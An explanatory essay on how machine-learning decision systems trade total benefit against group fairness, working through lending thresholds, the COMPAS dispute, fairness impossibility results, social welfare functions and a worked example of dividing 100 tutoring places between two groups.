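# Fairness and total benefit in machine-learning decisions: how they are traded off and how the chosen weight can be explained

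## Predictions, decisions, total benefit and group fairness

In machine learning, a computer program finds patterns in past cases and uses them to make estimates about new ones. Banks use it to estimate whether an applicant will repay a loan, and courts to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. Schools and hospitals can use it to rank people for scarce places or treatments. An organisation that uses such a system (the decision maker) has to choose the system's aim. One possible aim is the greatest total benefit, meaning the sum of the good done to everyone affected, with each person counting equally. Another is a fair distribution between social groups, such as men and women or Black and white applicants. If the decision maker wants some of both, it has to decide how much of one to give up for the other, and that choice affects the people the system makes decisions about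 (the decision subjects).

The debate over how to define fairness predates machine-learning decisions. As Matsui Smola and Smola recount in *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026), researchers in the 1960s and 1970s proposed several definitions of fairness for educational and employment tests, and showed that they could not all hold at once. The debate resumed in 2016, when journalists accused the makers of a risk score for American courts of racial bias.

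### One loan, from data to consequence

A lending decision, like most machine-learning decisions, starts with data. In *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018) used 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, on a scale from 300 to 850. The records also showed who later defaulted, defined as leaving a debt unpaid for at least 90 days on at least one account in the following 18 to 24 months. A bank can use such records to calculate the share of people at each score who repaid. That share is its prediction for a new applicant with the same score, an estimated probability of repayment.

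The bank still needs a decision rule to turn the predicted probability of repayment into a yes or a no. The usual rule is a threshold, where the bank approves everyone whose probability of repayment reaches a certain level. Each loan then earns the bank interest or loses it money, and leaves the borrower better or worse off. Liu and colleagues assumed in their simulations that a repaid loan raises the borrower's credit score by 75 points and that a default lowers it by 150.

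Where the threshold should lie depends on what is at stake on each side. Gupta, Kalampalikis and colleagues (2026), in *First-See-Then-Design*, give a general formula, which becomes very simple if a refusal counts as zero. A loan is worth making when the probability of repayment, times the gain from repayment, is at least as large as the probability of default, times the loss from default. Solving for the probability gives

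threshold = loss from a default ÷ (loss from a default + gain from a repaid loan).

This much is easy. The hard part is to say whose losses and gains belong in the formula.

### Accuracy, the decision maker's utility and total benefit

Engineers usually train and grade a model by its accuracy, the share of cases it classifies correctly. Accuracy treats all errors alike, so refusing a person who would have repaid counts as much as lending to a person who defaults. This makes the loss and gain equal, and the formula then gives a threshold of 0.5.

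A bank weighs the two errors differently. In one of the settings that Liu and colleagues simulated, a default costs the bank four times what a repaid loan earns, so the bank maximises its profit by lending only to people whose probability of repaying is at least 4 ÷ 5, or 0.8. Profit is the bank's utility, and it doesn't include the effect on the borrower. A borrower gains 75 credit score points by repaying and loses 150 by defaulting, so the borrower's break-even probability is 150 ÷ 225, or two thirds. *Tracking and Improving Information in the Service of Fairness* (2019) states more generally that when the lender's threshold is higher than the borrowers', approving the people between the two thresholds can leave borrowers better off than the lender's most profitable policy would.

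Total benefit combines the bank's and the borrower's gains and losses, which must be in the same unit because credit-score points can't be added to dollars. Suppose the bank earns $100 on a repaid loan and loses $400 on a default, while the borrower gains the equivalent of $200 or loses the equivalent of $400. These amounts are invented but keep the simulation's ratios. Together the two gain $300 or lose $800, so the threshold for total benefit is a repayment probability of 800 ÷ 1,100, or about 0.73. Four applicants would then fare as follows.

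| Probability of repayment | Bank's expected gain | Borrower's expected gain | Sum | Rule for greatest accuracy | Rule for greatest profit | Rule for greatest total benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | +$25 | +$110 | +$135 | approve | approve | approve |
| 0.75 | −$25 | +$50 | +$25 | approve | refuse | approve |
| 0.70 | −$50 | +$20 | −$30 | approve | refuse | refuse |
| 0.60 | −$100 | −$40 | −$140 | approve | refuse | refuse |

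A profit-seeking bank turns away an applicant with a 0.75 chance of repaying, although the loan would do more good than harm. At 0.70, the borrower would still gain on average, but the bank would lose more than the borrower gained. At 0.60, the loan would hurt both on average, but a bank that cared only about accuracy would still make it because repayment is more likely than default.

The 0.73 threshold is less certain than the others because it depends on how much a dollar benefits a borrower compared with the bank's owners. If a dollar benefits the borrower more, the threshold falls towards two thirds, because total benefit gives equal weight to people, not to dollars. Adding up gains is also only one way to combine them; other formulas give extra weight to whoever has least.

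Researchers often use accuracy as a stand-in for the decision maker's utility, which can mislead. Gupta and colleagues took lending rules that struck the best compromises between accuracy and a standard fairness measure on a German credit dataset, then evaluated them by profit and by the borrowers' welfare. Many turned out to be poor compromises by those measures. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) models how decisions change the people who later reapply. In that model, a decision maker who counts only errors can end up making fewer of them because the applicants have become less qualified. If applicants have an even chance of repaying, a classifier will be wrong about half of them whether it accepts or refuses them. If their chance falls to one in ten, it can refuse them all and be wrong about only a tenth, so its error rate falls even though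 the applicants are worse off.

### Three measures of group fairness

Accuracy, profit and total benefit are sums over the whole population, so none of them shows which group the approved applicants come from. Group fairness, by contrast, requires some average, such as the approval rate, to be similar across social groups, and the choice of average makes a large difference.

Demographic parity requires equal rates of favourable decisions:

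P(approved | group 1) = P(approved | group 2).

In a related version, each group's share of the approvals must match its share of the population. The measure is easy to check because it needs no information about who would repay. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, considers it well suited to employment and admissions, where law or policy may call for equal proportions, but hard to justify for predictions of crime. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, object that a bank could satisfy it by choosing carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, as long as the percentages match. They also object that if the groups repay at different rates, the measure rules out even a perfect predictor, one that approves exactly the people who will repay.

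Hardt and colleagues proposed equal opportunity in its place, which compares only the people who qualify:

P(approved | would repay, group 1) = P(approved | would repay, group 2).

The condition does not restrict how the bank treats people who would default. A perfect predictor always meets it, and better data make it easier to meet. A stricter condition, equalised odds, also requires equal approval rates across groups among people who would default.

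Equal predictive value starts from the decision and looks at what follows:

P(repays | approved, group 1) = P(repays | approved, group 2).

Chouldechova calls this predictive parity. Its counterpart for scores is calibration, which in the loan case means that in each group, about 70% of people with a 0.7 estimated probability of repaying do repay. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, explain that calibration matters because if the same score meant different risks in different groups, a decision maker would have a reason to treat people with that score differently according to their group.

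None of these measures captures benefit. In simulations by Liu and colleagues, when a default cost the bank four times the profit on a repaid loan, demographic parity led the bank to make so many risky loans to Black borrowers that their average credit score fell. Equal opportunity did not lower their average score. Demographic parity did not lower it either when a default cost ten times the profit, because the bank then lent more cautiously. Whether equal approval rates help the group with the lower rate therefore depends on how loans affect the people at the margin, which approval rates do not measure.

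### Why the measures conflict

Suppose 100 urban and 100 rural people apply to the bank for loans, and 80 of the urban applicants and 40 of the rural applicants would repay. These shares, 80% and 40%, are the groups' base rates. Suppose also that the bank approves 80 urban applicants, of whom 72 repay, and 40 rural applicants, of whom 36 repay.

Equal opportunity holds because the bank approves 90% of the applicants who would repay in each group (72 of 80 urban and 36 of 40 rural). Equal predictive value also holds, because 90% of the approved applicants in each group repay. Demographic parity fails, because the bank approves 80% of urban applicants and 40% of rural ones. The bank could equalize the approval rates by approving 80 rural applicants, but only 40 rural applicants would repay, so at most half of the rural loans would be repaid. Or it could cut urban approvals to 40, but then at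 most half of the 80 urban applicants who would repay could get a loan, compared with 90% of their rural counterparts.

No cleverer rule escapes this. In any group there are two ways to count the approved people who repay, and they must agree:

approval rate × predictive value = base rate × approval rate among those who would repay.

If predictive value and the approval rate among those who would repay are the same in both groups but the base rates differ, the overall approval rates must also differ, unless the bank approves nobody who would repay.

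The example hides another inequality. The bank lent to 8 of the 20 urban applicants who went on to default (40%) but to only 4 of the 60 rural ones (about 7%). Chouldechova derived a formula for this side of the ledger. With p for the base rate, v for predictive value and t for the approval rate among those who would repay,

approval rate among those who would default = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × t.

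If v and t are equal across groups but p differs, the result must differ too. In lending, this may look like mere luck for some of the urban applicants. In a court, the flagged outcome is a crime and a flag may lead to jail, so the same inequality means that innocent people in one group face detention more often.

Kleinberg and colleagues proved a version for scores instead of yes-or-no decisions. Their three conditions are calibration within each group, equal average scores across groups among people who turn out to have the outcome, and equal average scores across groups among people who do not. All three can hold together only if prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal, and they can nearly hold only if one of those cases nearly does. The theorem applies to human judgement as well as software. Matsui Smola and Smola show that, when base rates differ, no informative but imperfect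 score can combine any two of equal score distributions, equal error rates at every threshold, and equal meaning of each score. The bank above managed two equalities only because it had to meet them at a single cut-off, not across the whole score, and could ignore the errors among defaulters.

These results concern exact equality, but a regulator might reasonably care more about how large the inequalities are. For scores that are calibrated over the population as a whole, *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (Elzayn and Goldin, 2026) shows that miscalibration within groups and the gaps in average scores, suitably weighted, add up to a fixed "total unfairness budget". The budget equals the model's mean squared error times a measure of how differently the outcomes fall between the groups. In the loan example, urban applicants make up two thirds of those who repay and a quarter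 of those who default, a difference of about 0.42. A change that leaves the model's error the same can only shift unfairness from one kind to another, while halving the error halves the budget. The sum is a net figure, so gaps in opposite directions can cancel in the total even though both remain. The sum does not include violations of demographic parity, and better prediction does not make demographic parity compatible with the other criteria.

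The best-known dispute over these measures is about COMPAS, a score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016), an investigation for the news organisation ProPublica, examined the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida. Among defendants who did not reoffend within two years, 44.9% of Black defendants and 23.5% of white defendants had been labelled high-risk. Among those who did reoffend, 47.7% of white defendants and 28.0% of Black defendants had been labelled low-risk (*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, 2026). The developer, Northpointe, rejected the charge of racial bias. Equivant's *Response to ProPublica* defends the score by citing predictive parity, meaning that similar shares of the people labelled high-risk in each group reoffended. Both sides' figures were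 broadly correct. In the data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, and Chouldechova showed that when base rates differ this much, equal predictive value leads to unequal error rates.

The base rates themselves may be unreliable. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that a mistake in how ProPublica assembled its data had inflated the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%, though it barely changed the error rates. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) disputes the assumption behind the comparison, on the grounds that there is no evidence that Black people commit crimes at a significantly higher rate than others. The arithmetic still holds, since it applies to whatever the records contain. But if the records are skewed, people with the same recorded outcome may not have behaved alike, and there is much less reason to require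 equality between them.

### A hundred tutoring places

In a simpler, invented example of the trade-off, a city has 100 tutoring places and two equally large groups of pupils, A and B. A model estimates how much a place would raise each pupil's chance of graduating. This differs from the chance of graduating itself, because a pupil who would graduate anyway gains nothing from tutoring, however accurately the model predicts that they will graduate.

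Within each group the city gives places first to the pupils who would gain most, so every further place adds a little less. The *a*-th place given to A adds 1 − 0.005*a* expected graduates, and the *b*-th place given to B adds 0.8 − 0.005*b*. (The figures are generous to tutoring.) If the city can divide places as finely as it likes, adding up these gains gives

graduates added in A = *a* − 0.0025*a*²

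graduates added in B = 0.8*b* − 0.0025*b*².

The total is greatest when the last place is worth the same in both groups. If it were worth more in A, the city could add graduates by moving a place there, and likewise for B. With *b* = 100 − *a*, the condition is

1 − 0.005*a* = 0.8 − 0.005(100 − *a*),

which gives *a* = 70 and *b* = 30. The last place then adds 0.65 graduates in either group. Group A has 57.75 additional graduates and group B has 21.75, for a total of 79.5, and no other division of the places does better.

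At 70/30 the city applies one threshold to everybody, giving a pupil a place if it would add at least 0.65 to the chance of graduating. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017) proved a similar result for courts in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*. A court that wants to prevent as much violent crime as it can, net of the cost of detention, should detain everyone above a single level of risk, whatever their race. Equal detention rates generally require a separate threshold for each group. They point out that a single threshold can also be considered fair, because it holds every individual to the same standard.

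A pupil in group B might object that 30 places are too few because the groups are equally large. Demographic parity would give each group 50 places. The threshold would then rise to 0.75 in A and fall to 0.55 in B, so a pupil in A who would gain 0.7 would not get a place, while a pupil in B who would gain 0.6 would.

The other measures lead to different allocations. What equal opportunity requires depends on who counts as qualified. If the bar is a gain of at least 0.65, every qualified pupil already has a place at 70/30, so no change is needed. If the bar is 0.5, there are 100 qualified pupils in A and 60 in B, and giving places to the same fraction of qualified pupils in each group means 62.5 places for A and 37.5 for B. Equal predictive value, translated as the same average gain per place, would instead move places from B to A. At 70/30 a place adds 0.825 graduates on average in A and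 0.725 in B, and the averages are equal only when A has 90 places and B has 10. The city therefore cannot decide which group should get more places by appealing to fairness in general.

The 70/30 division produces the most graduates, but several others are arguably fairer. The city has to decide whether to move away from 70/30, how far to go, and what to tell the pupils in both groups.

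## Welfare functions that build fairness into what is maximised

The city can depart from 70/30 by changing what it maximises. A social welfare function is a formula that combines the benefits of all people or groups into one number. The city then picks the division of places that gives the highest number. The formulas differ in how much weight they give to benefits for people who already have a lot. In the formulas below, *x* is the number of graduates that tutoring adds in group A and *y* is the number it adds in group B.

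### The sum, with and without weights

The plain sum is the utilitarian formula:

W = x + y.

Maximising total well-being leads to 70/30. The economist John Harsanyi gave the best-known modern defence of this rule. In 1953 he imagined someone who must choose between societies while having an equal chance of turning out to be any person in them. A rational chooser would pick the society with the highest average well-being, which is also the one with the highest total if the population is fixed. Similarly, a pupil who did not yet know whether they would be in A or B would pick 70/30, because it gives the best chance of graduating. In 1955 Harsanyi added a proof that does not rely on the thought experiment. If individuals and society both choose consistently between risky prospects, and society is indifferent whenever every individual is, then social welfare must be a weighted sum of individual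 well-being. Showing that the weights are equal requires the further premise that everyone counts alike.

A pupil who already knows that they are in B has less reason to be satisfied with 70/30. The city could respond by counting benefits to B more heavily:

W = x + w·y.

The best division is now the one where the last place in A adds *w* times as many graduates as the last place in B. For a 60/40 split, those places add 0.7 and 0.6 graduates, so *w* is 0.7 ÷ 0.6, or about 1.17. For a 50/50 split, they add 0.75 and 0.55, so *w* is about 1.36. Moving the first ten places to B lowers the total from 79.5 to 79 graduates, and moving the next ten lowers it to 77.5.

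The weighted sum is also the general form that Rosenfeld and Xu (2026), in *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning*, recommend to designers of learning systems. They point out that equal weights are themselves a choice. Accuracy is total welfare when all weights are equal and everybody gains one unit from a correct prediction and nothing from a wrong one. A designer who maximises accuracy has therefore taken a position, perhaps without noticing, on how welfare should be distributed.

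A fixed weight stays the same however much the favoured group gains, which becomes a problem when the weight is large. With *w* = 3, the city would give 95 places to group B and only 5 to group A. B would have about 53 additional graduates and A about 5, yet each further graduate in B would still count three times as much as one in A.

### Priority to the worse off

The philosopher Derek Parfit used the name "priority view" for the idea that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. On this view the weight has to fall as a group's benefits rise, which the following formula achieves with a single parameter, α:

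W = (x^(1 − α) + y^(1 − α)) ÷ (1 − α), or W = log x + log y if α = 1.

One more graduate in B then counts (x/y)^α times as much as one more in A. If A has twice as many additional graduates as B, that weight is 1 when α is 0, about 1.4 when α is 0.5, 2 when α is 1, and 4 when α is 2. The weight is also 1 if both groups have the same number of additional graduates. If B has more and α is above 0, one more graduate in A counts for more than one more in B.

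Economists call α the degree of inequality aversion and associate the formula with Anthony Atkinson, who used it in 1970 to measure inequality of income. Engineers who share out capacity in telephone and computer networks call it alpha-fairness. At α = 0 the formula is the plain sum. As α grows, the group with less dominates the result more and more, until in the limit only the smaller of *x* and *y* matters. For the tutoring places this gives:

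| Rule | α | Places for A / B | Graduates added in A | Graduates added in B | Total | Weight of one more graduate in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 0 | 70 / 30 | 57.8 | 21.8 | 79.5 | 1.00 |
| In between | 0.5 | 56 / 44 | 47.8 | 30.6 | 78.5 | 1.25 |
| Nash product | 1 | 51 / 49 | 44.5 | 33.2 | 77.7 | 1.34 |
| In between | 2 | 47 / 53 | 41.8 | 35.1 | 77.0 | 1.42 |
| Max-min | infinite | 42 / 58 | 37.8 | 37.8 | 75.7 | 1.54 |

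(Because of rounding, the two groups' figures do not always add up to the total.)

Few people have an intuition about whether α should be 0.5 or 2. Atkinson's method translates each α into the smallest total that the city would accept, if the two groups shared it equally, in exchange for the 79.5 graduates at 70/30. That total is 75.2 with α = 0.5, 70.9 with α = 1 and 63.2 with α = 2. Under max-min it is 43.5, twice what B has now.

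*Fairness Behind a Veil of Ignorance* (Heidari, Gummadi and colleagues, 2018) argues for this family of formulas over others by showing that it contains every continuous welfare function that meets four conditions. The function must rank an outcome higher if it is better for everyone. The ranking must depend on how much each individual has, not on who they are. It must not be affected by people whose benefits are the same under all the alternatives, or by a change of unit that applies to everyone. (The paper's parameter runs the other way, so that 1 stands for the sum and minus infinity for max-min.) If α is above zero, moving some benefit from a better-off to a worse-off person, without reversing their positions, always raises welfare.

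The reasons for choosing an α above zero are less settled than the mathematics. Heidari and colleagues argue that people who disliked risk, and did not know who they would be, would insure against ending up with little. They credit this "veil of ignorance" to the philosopher John Rawls, but their calculation assumes an equal chance of being anyone, which is closer to Harsanyi's approach. Harsanyi would have objected to applying the curve to well-being itself, because his measure of well-being already includes a person's attitude to risk, and the curve would count it twice. The objection is weaker if *x* and *y* are graduates or dollars, which may do less good the more of them a group has. Parfit argues, without relying on risk, that a benefit to someone badly off matters more even if it is no larger.

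### The Nash product and the max-min rule

At α = 1, maximising the sum of the logarithms is the same as maximising the product:

W = x · y.

The mathematician John Nash derived this rule in 1950 as the solution to a bargaining problem. He assumed that the two sides leave no joint gain unused, that sides in identical positions get the same, that the units each side uses to measure its benefits make no difference, and that removing options nobody would have chosen changes nothing. Maximising the product is the only rule that satisfies all four assumptions. In the city's case, moving a place from A to B raises the product as long as B's percentage gain exceeds A's percentage loss. At 70/30, moving one place would reduce A's additional graduates by about 1.1% and increase B's by about 3%. The product is highest at roughly 51/49, where the two percentages are equal and the total is 77.7 graduates.

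A bargain may not be a good model of fairness, because the result depends on what each side would have if talks failed. The example assumes that both groups would then get no tutoring. If A could afford private tutors, the product of the gains from a deal would reflect that advantage. Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed a different bargaining solution, which gives both sides the same fraction of the most they could have had. All 100 places would add 75 graduates in A or 55 in B, and a split of about 52/48 gives each group 60% of its maximum. The two arguments are quite different but lead to splits only one place apart, partly because of the numbers chosen.

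The max-min rule looks only at whoever has least:

W = the smaller of x and y.

Its moral source is Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971), which holds that inequalities are acceptable only if they benefit the worst-off. Rawls's choosers behind the veil do not know who they will be. Unlike Harsanyi's, they also have no probabilities for the positions they might end up in, so they guard against the worst one. Rawls meant the principle for a society's basic institutions and for goods such as income and opportunity, so applying it to one city's tutoring scheme goes beyond his own use of it.

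For the city, max-min means moving places to B until *x* equals *y*. The squared terms in the two formulas cancel, leaving 1.3*a* = 55, so A gets about 42 places and B about 58. Each group then has 37.8 additional graduates, for a total of 75.7. Compared with the Nash product, B gains 4.7 graduates and A loses 6.7.

The sacrifice here is modest, but the max-min rule sets no limit on it. Heidari and colleagues give an example with five people in which one model yields a benefit of 0.8 to each person and another yields 0.78, 0.9, 0.92, 1.1 and 1.3. Max-min selects the first because its lowest benefit is higher (0.8 rather than 0.78), even though the other four people get less and the total is 4 instead of 5. Maximising either the sum or the Nash product selects the second.

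### A floor, and a limit on sacrifice

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued in 1987 that it matters morally whether people have enough, but that equality does not matter in itself. This sufficiency view can be expressed as maximising *x* + *y* with a floor that neither *x* nor *y* may fall below. A floor of 20 additional graduates changes nothing in the example, since B already has 21.75. A floor of 25 moves the division to 65/35 and lowers the total by about 0.1 graduates, and a floor of 30 moves it to 57/43 and lowers the total by 0.9. The highest floor the city can guarantee to both groups is 37.8, the max-min result.

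The floor is hard to set because someone must decide how much is enough. Above the floor, the rule treats groups as the plain sum does, so a large gap between them can remain. If the groups cannot both reach the floor, the rule needs a supplement. With 100 places, for example, the city could lift either group to the floor of 40 additional graduates, but not both. If it counted only the groups that reach the floor, it would have no reason to help the other one.

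Another family of formulas limits how much the city gives up for the worse-off group. Chen and Hooker (2022), in *Fairness through Social Welfare Optimization*, describe a version that gives special priority to everyone whose benefit is within a chosen distance Δ of the lowest. They consider Δ easier to interpret than α. With two groups, however, the best division jumps from 70/30 to 42/58 when Δ passes about 3.8 graduates, and no value of Δ gives a division in between. The switching point is the number of graduates the city loses by choosing max-min, so in this case Δ is the largest loss the city would accept.

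### Welfare as an alternative to parity

Chen and Hooker want designers to maximise welfare functions like these instead of enforcing demographic parity, equal opportunity or equal predictive value. They object that those measures ignore benefit and require somebody to decide which groups to protect, and that researchers don't agree on which measure suits which case. They also object that the measures contain no principle for balancing fairness against total benefit, whereas someone who picks a welfare function has to state the balance openly.

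Chen and Hooker tested the idea on a German dataset of 1,000 people classed as good or bad credit risks. An ordinary model approved 82% of qualified applicants under 35 and 91% of older ones. They then used the model only to predict repayment, and divided a fund of 5,000 among 200 applicants by maximising different welfare functions. Maximising the plain sum favoured the older group. The Nash rule brought the two groups' shares of the money they had requested closer together without using anyone's age group, but somewhat reduced total lending. The test was small, and the researchers generated the requested amounts at random and counted a default as no benefit to the borrower rather than as a harm.

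A welfare function can also be part of training the model itself. Heidari and colleagues trained a model to minimise prediction errors while keeping average welfare at or above a set minimum. They calculated welfare using a curve that favours people with low benefits. Because of the curve's shape, a computer can solve the problem exactly and quickly for many common models. They tested the method on the COMPAS data and on a dataset for predicting neighbourhood crime rates. As they raised the required level of welfare, inequality between individuals and differences in error rates between racial groups fell, but accuracy also declined.

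Part of that success came from making predictions more favourable for everyone. To meet a high welfare requirement, the crime model added a constant to all its predictions (higher predictions counted as more favourable). The gap between the average predictions for mostly white and mostly non-white neighbourhoods shrank at first and then widened again, since adding the same amount to both averages leaves the gap unchanged. On the COMPAS data, the gap in wrongly unfavourable predictions disappeared once everyone received a prediction at least as favourable as they deserved. A city with 100 places or a bank with a fixed fund cannot give everyone a more favourable decision.

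Welfare functions can also be used to judge the parity measures. In *Assessing Group Fairness with Social Welfare Optimization* (2024), Chen, Hooker and Leben worked out which values of α lead to parity when a decision maker can select only a given number of people. The best policy ranks people by how much selecting them would raise welfare, which depends on how well off they already are. Suppose a loan would raise one person's well-being from 2 units to 3 and another's from 1 to 1.8. The plain sum favours the first person, who gains more. With α = 1, the second person ranks higher, because a rise of 80% counts for more than a rise of 50%.

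Chen and colleagues simulated a disadvantaged group that starts lower and on average gains less from selection. With 60% of the population selected, equal selection rates corresponded to an α of 0.83. The matching value was below 1 in most of their scenarios, so maximising the Nash product (α = 1) would select a larger share of the disadvantaged group than of everyone else. Equal opportunity usually corresponded to a still lower α when few people could be selected. They conclude that parity often reflects a modest concern for fairness. This doesn't hold in the tutoring example, where equal numbers of places correspond to an α of about 1.2. The conclusion also fails when selection harms some people, as when a family loses its home after defaulting on a mortgage. In one simulated scenario, a third of the disadvantaged group would have been worse off if selected, and no value of α led to equal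 rates when 80% of the population was selected.

### The weights implied by an existing system

Most decision makers have never written down a welfare function, but an analyst can still work out which weights would make their decisions the best ones. The 1.36 above is one such weight. A city that chose 50/50 because equal numbers looked fair would have acted as if a graduate in B counted 1.36 times as much as one in A.

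Hu and Chen (2018), in *Welfare and Distributional Impacts of Fair Classification*, applied this reasoning to loans. They supposed that a planner gives a limited number of loans to the people with the largest gain in well-being multiplied by the weight on that person's well-being, and asked when a classifier that ranks applicants by score would choose the same people. For the choices to match, two applicants with the same score must have the same product of weight and gain. If a loan does a poor applicant twice as much good as a rich applicant with the same score, the rich applicant's well-being must have twice the weight. A bank that ignores income can therefore be acting as if it valued richer people's welfare more.

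*Fair Classification and Social Welfare* (Hu and Chen, 2020) extended the result by showing that some set of weights exists for any set of decisions a classifier produces, with each person's weight inversely proportional to what they gain from a favourable decision. Because weights exist even for careless or malicious decisions, finding them does not justify the decisions. The weights also depend on the analyst's assumptions about who gains how much, and with yes-or-no decisions the data usually allow a range of weights rather than a single value. The method is most useful for exposing a weight that nobody would defend in public.

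### Levelling down

The city could make the groups equal in a much worse way, by leaving B with 30 places, cutting A from 70 to 23 and keeping the other 47 empty. Each group would then have 21.75 additional graduates, so this division would score perfectly on a measure of the gap alone. None of the formulas in the table would ever rank it above 70/30, because A would have 36 fewer graduates and B would have no more.

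Parfit used cases like this to object to valuing equality in itself. If equality is good in itself, then a loss to the better-off that reduces inequality is in one respect an improvement, even if nobody gains. Parfit thought many people would find this absurd. The priority view avoids the problem because it gives weight to the position of the worse-off, not to the gap between them and the better-off.

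Hu and Chen found this problem in classifiers trained on American census records to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. They measured a group's welfare as the share of its members who received the favourable prediction. As they tightened a limit on the statistical link between sex and the classifier's scores, more women generally received favourable predictions and fewer men did. At some points, however, a stricter limit left both women and men with fewer favourable predictions than a looser one. Hu and Chen proved that always preferring the classifier with the stricter limit will sometimes violate the Pareto principle, that one should not choose an option when another is better for everybody.

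Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, explain why software levels down so readily. They imagine a system that predicts lung cancer and misses more future cases among Black patients than among white patients. The hospital can first reclassify Black patients whose risk is uncertain as high-risk, which catches more cancers but causes more false alarms. Once there are too many false alarms, the only way to close the remaining gap is to reclassify some white patients as low-risk, so that the system misses more of their cancers. A program that has to equalise the two groups' rates of missed cancers with the least loss of accuracy will do some of both from the start, because changing the most uncertain cases in each group reduces accuracy the least.

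Mittelstadt and colleagues ran the introductory examples of two widely used fairness toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360. In both, the software closed the gap between groups partly by raising the disadvantaged group's rate and partly by lowering the advantaged group's rate. Users would not have noticed, because the usual reports show only the difference between the groups. The researchers also cite work on computer vision in which most fairness methods lowered the detection rate for every group. They recommend guaranteeing each group a minimum rate instead.

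Their definition of levelling down excludes losses that are necessary for the other group's gain. When the city moves from 70/30 to 50/50, every place that A loses goes to a pupil in B, which is redistribution. The same applies to a hospital with a fixed number of scans. The toolkit examples had no fixed number of favourable decisions, so there is a stronger case for calling them levelling down, but using the same software could result in redistribution in one hospital and levelling down in another.

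The egalitarian philosopher Larry Temkin replies to Parfit that levelling down is better in one respect but not better overall, because equality is one value among several and well-being is another. Temkin also rejects the assumption behind Parfit's objection, that nothing can be worse in any respect unless it is worse for someone. Most people think a world in which the wicked flourish and the good suffer is bad in some way, even if no particular person would be better off in the alternative. Temkin's reply supports valuing equality, but it does not support a hospital that misses more cancers in order to equalise two rates.

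A more practical reply is that gaps do harm. Hu and Chen allow that a gap between groups can be objectionable enough to outweigh gains for the disadvantaged group. If employers in the city hire whoever is best qualified, pupils in B may lose jobs when more pupils in A earn diplomas, and taking places from A would then help B even if the places stayed empty. A welfare function can take this into account only if the city measures benefit in jobs rather than diplomas. It cannot include disapproval of the gap itself under Heidari and colleagues' conditions, which require that people whose own benefits stay the same do not affect the ranking.

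### Comparing benefits between people

All the calculations so far count a graduate in A and a graduate in B as equal benefits. Suppose a diploma does twice as much good for a pupil in B, perhaps because pupils in A have other routes to a decent job. The plain sum then gives B 73 places instead of 30. Max-min cuts B from 58 places to 37, because B now needs fewer graduates to be as well off as A. The Nash product stays at 51/49, because doubling B's benefits doubles the product for every possible split, so the same split is still the best.

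The sum requires the city to know how a gain in one group compares in size with a gain in the other, while max-min requires it to know which group is worse off. The Nash product requires neither, which is much of its appeal, but it does require a zero point from which to measure each group's benefits. The economist Lionel Robbins argued in the 1930s that no observation could establish that one person's satisfaction is greater than another's, and that such comparisons are value judgements. Governments still make these comparisons whenever they set taxes or ration medical care, and Hu and Chen think that a government may justifiably make them for credit too.

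The zero point matters for max-min as well. Suppose that without tutoring, 100 pupils in A and 80 in B would graduate. If the city applies max-min to the final number of graduates rather than the number tutoring adds, B gets 73 places instead of 58 and the total gain falls from 75.7 to 70.2. Whether the scheme should make up for disadvantages it didn't cause is a moral question, and the choice changes the result more than moving α from 1 to infinity does.

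Researchers often assign the benefits by hand. For the COMPAS data, Heidari and colleagues gave 1 unit to a person whom the model classified correctly, 0 to one who got an undeserved unfavourable prediction, and 1.5 to one who got an undeserved favourable one. When Chen and Hooker trained a loan model with a welfare function, they gave the undeserved favourable decision the lowest value, 0, because they reasoned that a borrower who defaults is worse off than one who never got the loan. Both choices are reasonable for their setting, but much depends on a few numbers that did not come from data. Health economists have a more developed unit, the quality-adjusted life year, which gives less weight to a year lived in poor health, but nothing comparable exists for loans or school places.

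Asking people how much they would benefit is risky, because anyone who knows that a high answer improves their chances has a reason to exaggerate. Rosenfeld and Xu raise this problem and discuss a school programme much like the city's, where some selected pupils don't take up their places and those who pass an exam don't all benefit equally. They also acknowledge that welfare is hard to measure, and that measuring it generally requires estimating what would have happened under a different policy.

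A published weight of 1.36 for group B could therefore mean two things. The city may believe that a diploma does 36% more good in B, which researchers could partly check by following graduates' later earnings and health. Or it may believe that the diplomas do equal good but that pupils in B have a stronger claim to them, in which case no study of graduates would show whether the weight is right.

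## Fairness as a limit and fairness as a penalty

Welfare functions change how the city combines benefits. Engineers more often keep the plain sum, measure unfairness separately, and then either cap it or charge for it. Let *B* be the total benefit of a decision rule and *U* its unfairness on some chosen measure. A fairness constraint caps the unfairness:

maximise B, subject to U ≤ ε.

The penalty form has no cap, but subtracts something for every unit of unfairness:

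maximise B − λ·U.

The limit ε (epsilon) is the most unfairness the decision maker will accept. The penalty weight λ (lambda) is how much benefit the decision maker would give up to remove one unit of unfairness.

### Two routes to 60/40

Suppose the city measures unfairness by how many more places one group gets than the other, which is 40 for a 70/30 split. The table gives the total for several splits, before and after subtracting a penalty of 0.05 or 0.1 graduates for each place of difference.

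| Places for A / B | Difference | Graduates added | After penalty, λ = 0.05 | After penalty, λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 / 30 | 40 | 79.5 | 77.5 | 75.5 |
| 65 / 35 | 30 | 79.4 | 77.9 | 76.4 |
| 60 / 40 | 20 | 79.0 | 78.0 | 77.0 |
| 55 / 45 | 10 | 78.4 | 77.9 | 77.4 |
| 50 / 50 | 0 | 77.5 | 77.5 | 77.5 |

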